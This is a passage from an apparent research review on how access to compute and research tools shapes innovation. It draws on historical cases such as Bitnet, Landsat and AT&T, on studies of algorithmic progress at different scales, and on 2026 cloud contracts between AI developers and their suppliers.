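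In the cloud studies, centrally owned infrastructure widened access. As Amazon and its rivals came to own more of the world's servers, the firms that gained most were young ones that could not have bought many of their own. The industries that benefited included online retail, where Amazon itself competed. However, the studies compare firms that used the cloud more with firms that used it less, so they cannot show whether young firms would have gained more from many small cloud companies than from a few large ones.

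### Bitnet and research partnerships

Access to research tools can also change who does research. Bitnet, an early computer network, let academics exchange email and data files. Three US universities had joined by the end of 1981, and 225 by 1990. In *Restructuring Research*, Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006) used papers in seven electrical engineering journals to compare pairs of universities before and after both had joined. Joint work rose by about 40% on average, relative to pairs in which at least one had not joined.

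Agrawal and Goldfarb divided 270 universities into three equal tiers by their earlier federal research funding. Partnerships between top and middle universities gained the most from the network, especially when the two were close together. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network allowed a division of labour. A well-funded laboratory could run an experiment with its lasers or robots, then send the data to a partner with the skills to analyse it. Middle-tier researchers thus took part in work that needed expensive equipment, though they depended on a partner who owned it.

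The number of papers in the seven journals did not grow over time, so this result is about who worked together, not how much research was done. Universities also chose when to join, and those expanding their research might have joined early. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022) found in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* that after a university joined Bitnet, inventors connected to it patented substantially more, mostly in new teams and on inventions close to science. Company inventors without university connections did not, so a general boom in patenting is a less likely explanation.

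### Satellite images and the variety of research

The US Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth since 1972. From 1985 to 1995 a private company ran the programme, charged $4,400 an image and prohibited scientists from sharing the images they bought. The government then took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed free sharing. A typical study of change in three places needed at least six images, which cost $26,400 under the company and $15,000 afterwards, or almost nothing if a colleague already had them.

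Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. Clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with few good satellite images by 1985. Cheaper access could help little there, so these blocks served as the comparison group. After 1995, the number of papers about the better-covered blocks roughly tripled relative to the comparison group, and the number of highly cited papers rose about sixfold. The sixfold figure is less certain because highly cited papers were rare, at about one a year for every 500 blocks.

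Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained disproportionately. Those who started using the images after 1995 tended to study neglected regions near their homes and to introduce new topics. One Chinese team used Landsat to study a disease spread by freshwater snails in Sichuan. Of these studies, this one provides the clearest evidence that wider access to a research tool can change what scientists study as well as how much they produce. Because the price cut and the right to share arrived together, the study cannot show which mattered more.

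The results held when the researchers left out blocks in China, where research was growing fast for other reasons. Landsat papers also increased more than other environmental research on the same places. Some of that growth could still have come from scientists switching to Landsat from other data, in which case the number of papers would overstate the gain in knowledge.

### Bell's patents in 1956

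AT&T's Bell System ran most of the US telephone network and included local telephone companies, the equipment maker Western Electric and the research laboratory Bell Labs. A 1956 antitrust settlement required it to license all its existing patents for free, including those unrelated to telephones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares how many later inventions built on Bell's patents with how many built on similar patents from other owners.

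Their 2017 working paper estimated the increase in later inventions at 17%, mostly from young and small companies. An earlier draft, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, found 7% more citations to Bell's patents and 17% more patents in the affected technical categories, so the size of the effect depends on the measure. In every version, opening the patents increased innovation by others, but the lasting increase came only outside telecommunications, the field where Bell had the most expertise.

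The settlement had left Bell's telephone monopoly intact. A small company could now use Bell's patents to design a better telephone switch, but its natural customers were Bell's local telephone companies, which bought their equipment from Western Electric. Free patents therefore helped only outsiders who could also reach customers, such as companies in other industries, which could sell to anyone.

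### The break-up of 1984

If a closed market held back telephone inventions, opening it should have increased them. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies in 1984, after a second antitrust case. The new owners could buy equipment from any supplier, and did, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023).

*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that total US telecommunications patents rose by 19% after the breakup and became more diverse. Companies unconnected with Bell drove the increase. Bell Labs' patents fell by about 100 a year, but Bell's successor companies produced as many top inventions as before. The fall at Bell Labs fits Schumpeter's argument that monopoly encourages innovation, but the overall rise better fits Arrow's argument that competition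 does, because outsiders more than made up for the fall.

Together, the two cases support the explanation that the obstacle was competitors' lack of access to customers, since the telephone field responded to the second remedy and not the first. The evidence is still limited to one company in one country. Comparing telephones with other fields cannot rule out the effects of changes specific to telephones, such as the arrival of fibre-optic cable and digital switching in the 1980s. New competitors may also patent more readily than a monopolist, to protect themselves from each other, so the 19% increase in patents may overstate the increase in innovation. Bell Labs' greatest inventions, such as the transistor, were so rare that a few years without one would be weak evidence about the break-up's effect.

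### US limits on chip sales to China

The US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, turned to chips that the rules still allowed, more efficient software and models that needed less compute. This is consistent with scarce compute changing the direction of research. But developers everywhere had reason to reduce their computing costs, and the paper doesn't compare Chinese developers with similar ones who kept full access.

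*Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, presented at a conference in April 2026, reports that successive rounds of restrictions were followed by gains on AI benchmarks. This does not show that the restrictions caused the gains, or even that they did no harm. For example, if Chinese models' average score rose from 40 to 70 while scores elsewhere rose from 40 to 80, a before-and-after comparison would show a gain of 30 points, but a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the gain elsewhere, would show a loss of 10.

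Finding a good comparison group for Chinese developers is difficult. When chip production is limited, the chips that Nvidia doesn't sell in China go to developers elsewhere, so export controls may speed up those developers as well as slow Chinese ones. Published methods and models can instead narrow the gap between the two groups, because they let Chinese developers use advances made with chips they can't buy.

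It is also hard to tell who lost access, and when. C4ADS (2026), a US research group, used Chinese government records and trade data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes. US policy has also changed, and IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes how new licences again allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. But according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, the US Commerce Secretary said in April 2026 that Nvidia had not sold any there because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them. A shortage in 2026 was therefore partly the Chinese government's choice, and a study that attributed it entirely to US rules would be wrong.

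Other changes happened at the same time as the chip controls. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, found that US–China tensions made ethnically Chinese students 15% less likely to enter US doctoral programmes. If some of them stayed in China, Chinese laboratories gained talent while losing access to chips. Pilz and colleagues think that earlier US sanctions led Chinese owners to disclose less about their supercomputers, and that the chip controls may have added to this. A fall in the number of announced machines could therefore reflect secrecy rather than a lack of chips, although the number of Chinese systems in Pilz and colleagues' data rose again in 2024.

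Broader assessments disagree partly because they examine different outcomes. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the controls as effective, and estimates that Chinese chipmakers could not match the computing power of three million H200s before 2028 or 2029. Eye on China calls the results mixed, because Chinese frontier models have not fallen far behind and the share of AI chips that China supplies itself rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. These assessments are compatible, since China can be short of chips and still produce good models. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) similarly found that the controls had given the United States a commanding lead in some respects, but found it unclear whether that lead would last.

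A more convincing study could compare Chinese laboratories that had large stocks of Nvidia chips in October 2022 with those that had few. If the two groups had been publishing similar amounts on similar topics until then, later differences in their output and methods would be better evidence of how a chip shortage affects research, because national policy and the supply of graduates affected both groups.

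### Patents, web servers and AI chips

Any number of people can use a patent or a satellite image at once, and Bell could still use its own patents after they became free. But if a university gets an hour on an AI chip, a company cannot use that hour. The Bell and Landsat results are therefore a better guide to what happens when a developer publishes a method or releases a model than to what would happen if a government reassigned chips. Reassigning chips would bring a gain only if the new users did more with them than the old ones, which neither study tested.

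Early cloud services are a closer match, since servers are also limited in number. An AI start-up that wants to test an idea on a few rented chips is in much the same position as a web company in 2006 and probably benefits for the same reason. Frontier training is different because the first serious test may need thousands of chips for months. Ewens and colleagues found savings in early trials but none in running a business at scale, so their results give no reason to expect renting to make frontier training affordable. In a chip shortage, a young company may also have to wait behind much larger buyers.

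The Bell cases are most relevant to companies that operate at several levels of an industry. Free patents did little for telephone equipment makers while Bell controlled their customers. A free AI model may likewise do little for a company that cannot get enough chips to run it, or that can reach customers only through a rival's products. The comparison is weaker where companies can choose their suppliers. An AI developer can rent from several cloud companies, whereas a telephone equipment maker in 1956 had essentially one large customer. The comparison is closer for a developer whose software runs well on only one company's chips.

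## Controlled experiments: how much progress needs large clusters

A laboratory with few chips can still make an important advance if small experiments show which ideas are good. Researchers can test whether they do by training models with different methods and different amounts of compute. They have found many improvements that work at small scale, but the most valuable ones seem to have helped developers with large machines far more than those with small ones.

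### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach a certain accuracy and a new one needs 100, the new method's gain is 3.

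The researchers took a small modern Transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older version, such as the way the model marks word order, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. The actual figure was 7.9, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding outside estimates for better data and other methods they did not test raised the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

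The missing gains appeared when they compared the LSTM and the Transformer at several sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The figure of 7.9 was for an easy accuracy target. For a harder target, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. But replacing four of a Transformer's components with their 2017 versions made it slightly worse, by about the same factor at every size.

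Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, roughly the level that the trend for notable models had reached in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and data gives another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else together gives 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the same innovations give only about a 20-fold gain.

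A rule published in 2020 for balancing model size and data put most additional compute into bigger models. For 100 times as much compute, it prescribed a model 29 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. A 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that, for the same increase, the model and the text should each grow about tenfold. The gain of 3.7 assumes that developers had followed the 2020 rule, and for many models it is unclear whether they had.

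Part of what looks like steady invention may be the result of buying more chips. Even if nobody changes the method, a series of ever larger Transformers seems to become about 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

### A method that loses when small and wins when large

In these experiments, each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable error by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the Transformer. Suppose an old method improves at the LSTM's rate and a new one at the Transformer's, but the new one starts with 20% more error:

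| Units of compute | Error, old method | Error, new method | Compute the old method needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 6.00 | One-fifteenth as much |
| 1,000 | 3.15 | 3.16 | About the same |
| 1 million | 1.98 | 1.66 | 14 times as much |
| 1 billion | 1.25 | 0.87 | About 200 times as much |

On a graph with logarithmic scales, each method appears as a straight line, and the lines cross at about 1,000 units. A researcher who runs one test at 1 unit would reject the new method. In three tests, at 1, 10 and 100 units, its disadvantage would shrink from 20% to 13% to 6%, which suggests that it will eventually outperform the other method. A small laboratory can sometimes detect a method that works only at large scale, if it measures precisely enough and the lines stay straight.

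The main doubt about the figure of 3,360 is whether the lines stay straight. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, discussing an earlier version of the study, objected that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the frontier figures extended the trend over about five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues show that if the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the lines fixed at their measured values at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. They also note that LSTMs might do better if researchers tuned them as carefully as Transformers. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is much stronger than the evidence for its size at the frontier.

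### Sorting advances by the compute they need

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) sorted seven advances into those that help at any scale and those whose main benefits require a lot of compute. They estimated gains from published results, then tested five of the advances on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

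| Advance | Needs much compute? | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word | Yes | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention, which compares each word with only some earlier ones | Yes | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
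| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the finished model runs | Yes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings, which mark the position of words | No | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps the model's internal numbers in a steady range | No | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention, which moves data around the chip more efficiently | No | 1 (but 2–4 times as fast) | 1.06 | 1.00 |

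Sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed at the smaller size but added little at the larger one, as expected from the two-line example. But none of the methods in the group that needs much compute beat the baseline in these tests, so the evidence for their advantage at large scale comes from other studies. The methods that are supposed to help at any scale also lost part of their benefit in the larger model. Combining three of them gave a gain of 3.5 at the smaller size and 1.8 at the larger. Two sizes are too few to tell whether that decline would continue.

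Sources also disagree about whether the advantage of mixture of experts depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage grew with compute, although their estimates conflict, with one finding a sevenfold gain at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the other a twentyfold gain at only 10<sup>20</sup>. If the advantage does grow, the total for 2023 understates how much large developers gained.

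Better data may be more accessible to small laboratories. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0, and newer recipes gave 3.7. Most of the data gains came from selecting text more carefully, which takes skill more than compute. But Patel and Han warn that small models benefit most from careful selection, because they have little capacity to waste on poor text. Their comparison also measures little of the benefit of methods that stop very large training runs from breaking down, and these methods may be the main contribution of recent model research.

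All these figures describe pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Forethought suspects that these gains also depend on scale, since a model has to solve some problems before it can be rewarded, but nobody has measured the effect cleanly.

### What a small budget buys

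As chips get cheaper, more people can reach the scale at which a method starts to outperform its alternatives. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed academics about their chips and measured how long it would take to train well-known models on them. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 chips in three days. The paper found that four chips could train it in 18 days, which is 72 chip-days instead of 192.

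A formula in Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, gives an idea of what the $100,000 in that title buys now:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The calculation assumes a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, which achieves 15–35% of that speed in use and rents for $1.50–3.00 an hour. At 25% of peak and $2 an hour, $100,000 rents 50,000 chip-hours, or about 100 chips for three weeks, and buys 4.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. That is enough to train a model of about 19 billion parameters with the usual 20 word-pieces of text per parameter. Across the full ranges of speed and price, $100,000 buys 1.8 to 8.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

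This is more than the 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gains available in 2023, so a well-funded university group can now get nearly the full benefit of almost all the innovations they studied. According to a policy proposal that Forethought discusses, the largest current training runs use about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than 2,000 times what $100,000 buys. The group cannot benefit from methods that only start to help near that scale.

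One training run is also only part of a model's cost. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours to train. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.6 million, not counting the experiments that came before it.

### What small tests can settle

The Transformer is an encouraging example for small laboratories. Its inventors worked at Google, but by Sanderson and colleagues' figures, the larger of their original models took only 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train. By the formula above, that run would cost about $50 today. The field's most important advance was visible at a scale that almost any student can now afford, and its value grew as others added compute. Gundlach and colleagues ran their own final experiments in three days on eight chips released in 2017.

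The 2020 rule for balancing model size and data, by contrast, did not extrapolate well. Later researchers traced its error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. Within the range tested, the rule worked nearly as well as Chinchilla's, but it fell further behind at larger scales. The research behind it was good enough to guide the whole field, so even careful work does not guarantee that the results of a small test will hold at larger scales.

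Forethought argues that large clusters also make good ideas easier to recognise. If a method's true gain at frontier scale is 1,000, even a clumsy version might show a gain of 100. At a small scale where the method's true gain is 2, a clumsy version might lose to a well-tuned older method. A laboratory with little compute therefore needs better judgement to make the same discovery.

These experiments can show whether a project has a threshold, like the eight-unit one in the sixteen-unit example. They vary only the compute in each training run, so they can't show whether separate owners would try more varied ideas.

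### Can researchers replace compute?

A laboratory short of chips could hire more researchers to choose and design experiments better. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well this works in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They were studying whether AI systems could speed up AI research by doing it themselves, without more chips, but the estimate is also relevant to small laboratories.

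The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by *σ*%. The inputs are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If *σ* is 0, extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year. Their first specification takes researchers and raw compute as the inputs to research. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought far more compute per researcher, which gives an elasticity of substitution (*σ*) of 2.58. The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest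 models. The models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of *σ* was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

The two results have very different implications for a laboratory with a tenth of a rival's research compute and the same number of researchers. As an illustration, give the two inputs equal weight:

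| Specification | Research effort compared with the rival | Researchers needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compute, *σ* = 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many |
| Near-frontier experiments, *σ* = 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

The second row assumes that the smaller laboratory tests ideas on models as large as its rival's. It could instead run ten times as many experiments on smaller models, if the results extrapolate to larger ones. Which specification is right therefore depends partly on whether small tests are reliable.

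The available data can't settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year. A different constant ratio would leave both estimates unchanged, but a ratio that changed over time could bias both. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so that equation's close fit (it accounts for 98% of the variation) is weak evidence for it. Newer economic models haven't settled the question either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists compute for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves it for future research. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for its own research and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

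### Experiments and final training runs

Frontier developers spend far more on finding out what works than on training the models they release. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final training runs with total spending on compute for research and development:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
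| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost was for a single video model. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of computation than of spending, because chips sit idle more often between trials.

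Whitfill and Wu used a ratio of three to one between training compute and research compute, which seems to conflict with these figures. They took the ratio from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 spending. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, the reported figures were $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for research, and it is unclear exactly what each covers. If the $3 billion included trial runs, the two accounts are compatible.

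More recent accounts confirm that research takes a large share of compute, but they don't separate out experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of its models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users.

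According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs, but about 41 times as much on everything else. A large developer's advantage is therefore greater in finding advances than in carrying them out. A follower can avoid part of the search by learning what worked elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

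Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers (distillation). DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model, which has 37 billion parameters active at a time, to train smaller models. On competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but suggests that this is unlikely to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Large developers can also copy published ideas, and they can keep their best models private.

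The delay in using advances, as opposed to making them, is short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best models whose parameters anyone can download had trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026. But most downloadable models come from companies with substantial clusters of their own, so small laboratories depend on those companies continuing to release them.

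### Training across distant sites

If small owners could combine their chips over the internet, a large training run would not need one large cluster. The usual training method makes this difficult. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. At every step, each group calculates how each parameter should change, exchanges these changes with all the other groups, and applies the average, so the copies stay identical.

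For a model with 12 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, each exchange involves at least 24 gigabytes. Sending that much takes 38 seconds at 5 gigabits a second and 96 seconds at 2 gigabits a second. If the calculation for each step takes only a few seconds, the chips are idle most of the time. Links inside a data centre are far faster, which is part of the cost advantage of a single site.

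DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each site starts with the same model and trains its own copy for many steps. The sites then average the changes to their copies and use the result to update the shared model. With 100 steps between exchanges, the 38 seconds are spread over those steps, adding about 0.4 seconds to each.

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them can lose some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) tries to reduce this loss. Sites with slow or unreliable links may also still have to stop and wait for an exchange to finish. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets them continue when their copies agree only approximately, which keeps the chips busier but can make training less stable.

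Experiments in 2026 were considerably larger than laboratory demonstrations. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version of DiLoCo, developed by researchers at Google, in which a failure at one site does not stop the others. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the researchers used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits a second. The training used 236 times less bandwidth than conventional training and produced a model of the same quality as training in one data centre.

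*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained over the internet by participants who did not have to trust each other. If training used 20 word-pieces per parameter, it took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is 14 times what $100,000 buys but less than 1% of a frontier run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Better communication cannot close the rest of that gap, because small owners don't have enough chips. Suppose 100 universities each contributed 100 H100s and lost no time communicating with each other. At 25% of peak speed, their 10,000 chips would need about 470 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Large companies can also use DiLoCo to join their own data centres when no single site has enough power, so training can spread across more sites while the same companies still own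 the chips.

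## Case reports: company dealings, official inquiries and public computing

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from companies whose models compete with theirs. These suppliers could refuse to serve a rival, raise prices once the rival depends on them, or control how the rival reaches customers. In 2026, new contract terms between OpenAI and Microsoft, and the filings SpaceX and Anthropic made before going public, showed these relationships in unusual detail. Microsoft restricted where OpenAI could sell its models. SpaceX, however, set aside some of its own AI projects while it rented chips to two competitors.

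### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019 began an exclusive partnership, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The exclusivity ended first for computing, as OpenAI was already renting from Oracle, CoreWeave and others while Microsoft still had the sole right to resell OpenAI's models.

That right kept OpenAI from reaching some customers, because many businesses keep their data and software on Amazon's cloud and prefer to buy AI models there. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) describes an internal memo in which Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but complained that it had limited OpenAI's access to such businesses. Dresser was promoting a new partnership with Amazon at the time. Amazon's cloud chief,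 Matt Garman, who also had a commercial interest, gave a matching account in Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026), saying that customers had long asked for OpenAI's models.

By then OpenAI had an alternative. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that also added $100 billion over eight years to their existing $38 billion computing contract, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms with OpenAI, which it said would give both companies flexibility and certainty.

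| Term | Before | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales through other clouds | Microsoft had exclusive resale rights | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models | None |

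OpenAI's new products still launch first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Amazon announced the next day that it would sell OpenAI's models.

OpenAI gave up income in return for its freedom, since Microsoft no longer passes on a fifth of its sales. But Microsoft also gave up a right that had drawn customers away from Amazon for three years, and it did so when OpenAI could take its business elsewhere. The case is good evidence that an owner of infrastructure can control a developer's sales. It is much weaker evidence about research, because the partnership that restricted OpenAI also supplied money and machines for training its models.

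### Who depends on whom

A supplier can come to depend on its customer, too. A company that has borrowed heavily to build for one customer can't easily threaten to stop serving it. *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at more than $730 billion, including about $300 billion to Oracle, $250 billion to Microsoft and $138 billion to Amazon. Many of these sums are maximums, but at full value OpenAI's contracts could make up 45% of Oracle's order backlog and 37% of Microsoft's. On 4 December 2026, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below plan, Oracle's shares fell 9.4% and CoreWeave's fell 12.2%.

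Buyers of large computing contracts seem to be more concentrated than sellers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) attributes $730 billion of signed contracts to OpenAI and $672 billion to Anthropic. Their shares of the total give the buyers a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 4,000. The three largest suppliers, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, add only about 980 points to the sellers' index. The tally comes from a small stock-news site, counts contract ceilings in full and probably misses many smaller contracts, so it exaggerates how concentrated the buyers are. It still suggests that the two developers, unlike a start-up renting a hundred chips, have more bargaining power than their lack of hardware implies.

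### Anthropic's contracts with cloud companies

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Both companies and Microsoft also rent computers to Anthropic, sell its Claude models and offer models of their own. The table combines that article's amounts with contract terms from AIStockWire and Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

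| Supplier | Anthropic's payments | Until | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | 2033 | If Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | If Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033, in a September draft | After a serious breach, or for some capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
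| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

If Anthropic uses less computing than its agreed minimum, it has to pay Google the difference, and similar terms apply at Amazon, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Suppose a developer owes one supplier at least $10 billion a year and has used $8 billion of computing so far. The next $2 billion of computing from that supplier costs nothing extra, so a new supplier would have to give its computing away to win the work. Above the minimum, the two suppliers compete on price again.

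Minimum spending commitments therefore matter most when a developer grows more slowly than it expected. The Google and Amazon minimums average about $16 billion and $11 billion a year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on all its compute in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. If its spending kept growing at that rate, it would soon pass both minimums. If demand were lower than expected, it would have little reason to try a new supplier, even one with better chips. Anthropic told investors that it needed such commitments because the supply of compute would be the main limit on AI development.

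The cloud companies also handle much of Anthropic's sales. In 2023, purchases of Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft accounts brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue. By the first half of 2026, their share had reached 48%. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If nearly all of that went to the three cloud companies, they kept about a third of the $7.8 billion they sold. Epoch AI had estimated their share at 20% to 40%, based on press reports.

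Anthropic warned in its filing that these companies can see its prices and could favour their own models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A prospectus has to list such risks whether or not they have materialised, so the warning is evidence that the companies have an incentive to favour their own models, but not that they have done so. Selling through several clouds also gave Anthropic the reach that Dresser said OpenAI lacked.

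Investment gives the suppliers less control than its size suggests. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) puts Amazon's stake at close to 11% and that of Google's parent, Alphabet, at nearly 10%, but both hold non-voting shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The stakes give Amazon and Google a weak reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If Google's own models took $1 of value from Anthropic, Google would lose about 10 cents on its shares.

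### Anthropic and SpaceX

In early 2026, Anthropic ran short of compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth but was growing 80-fold a year, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Customers complained about limits on their use of Claude. SpaceX then agreed to provide all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, within a month.

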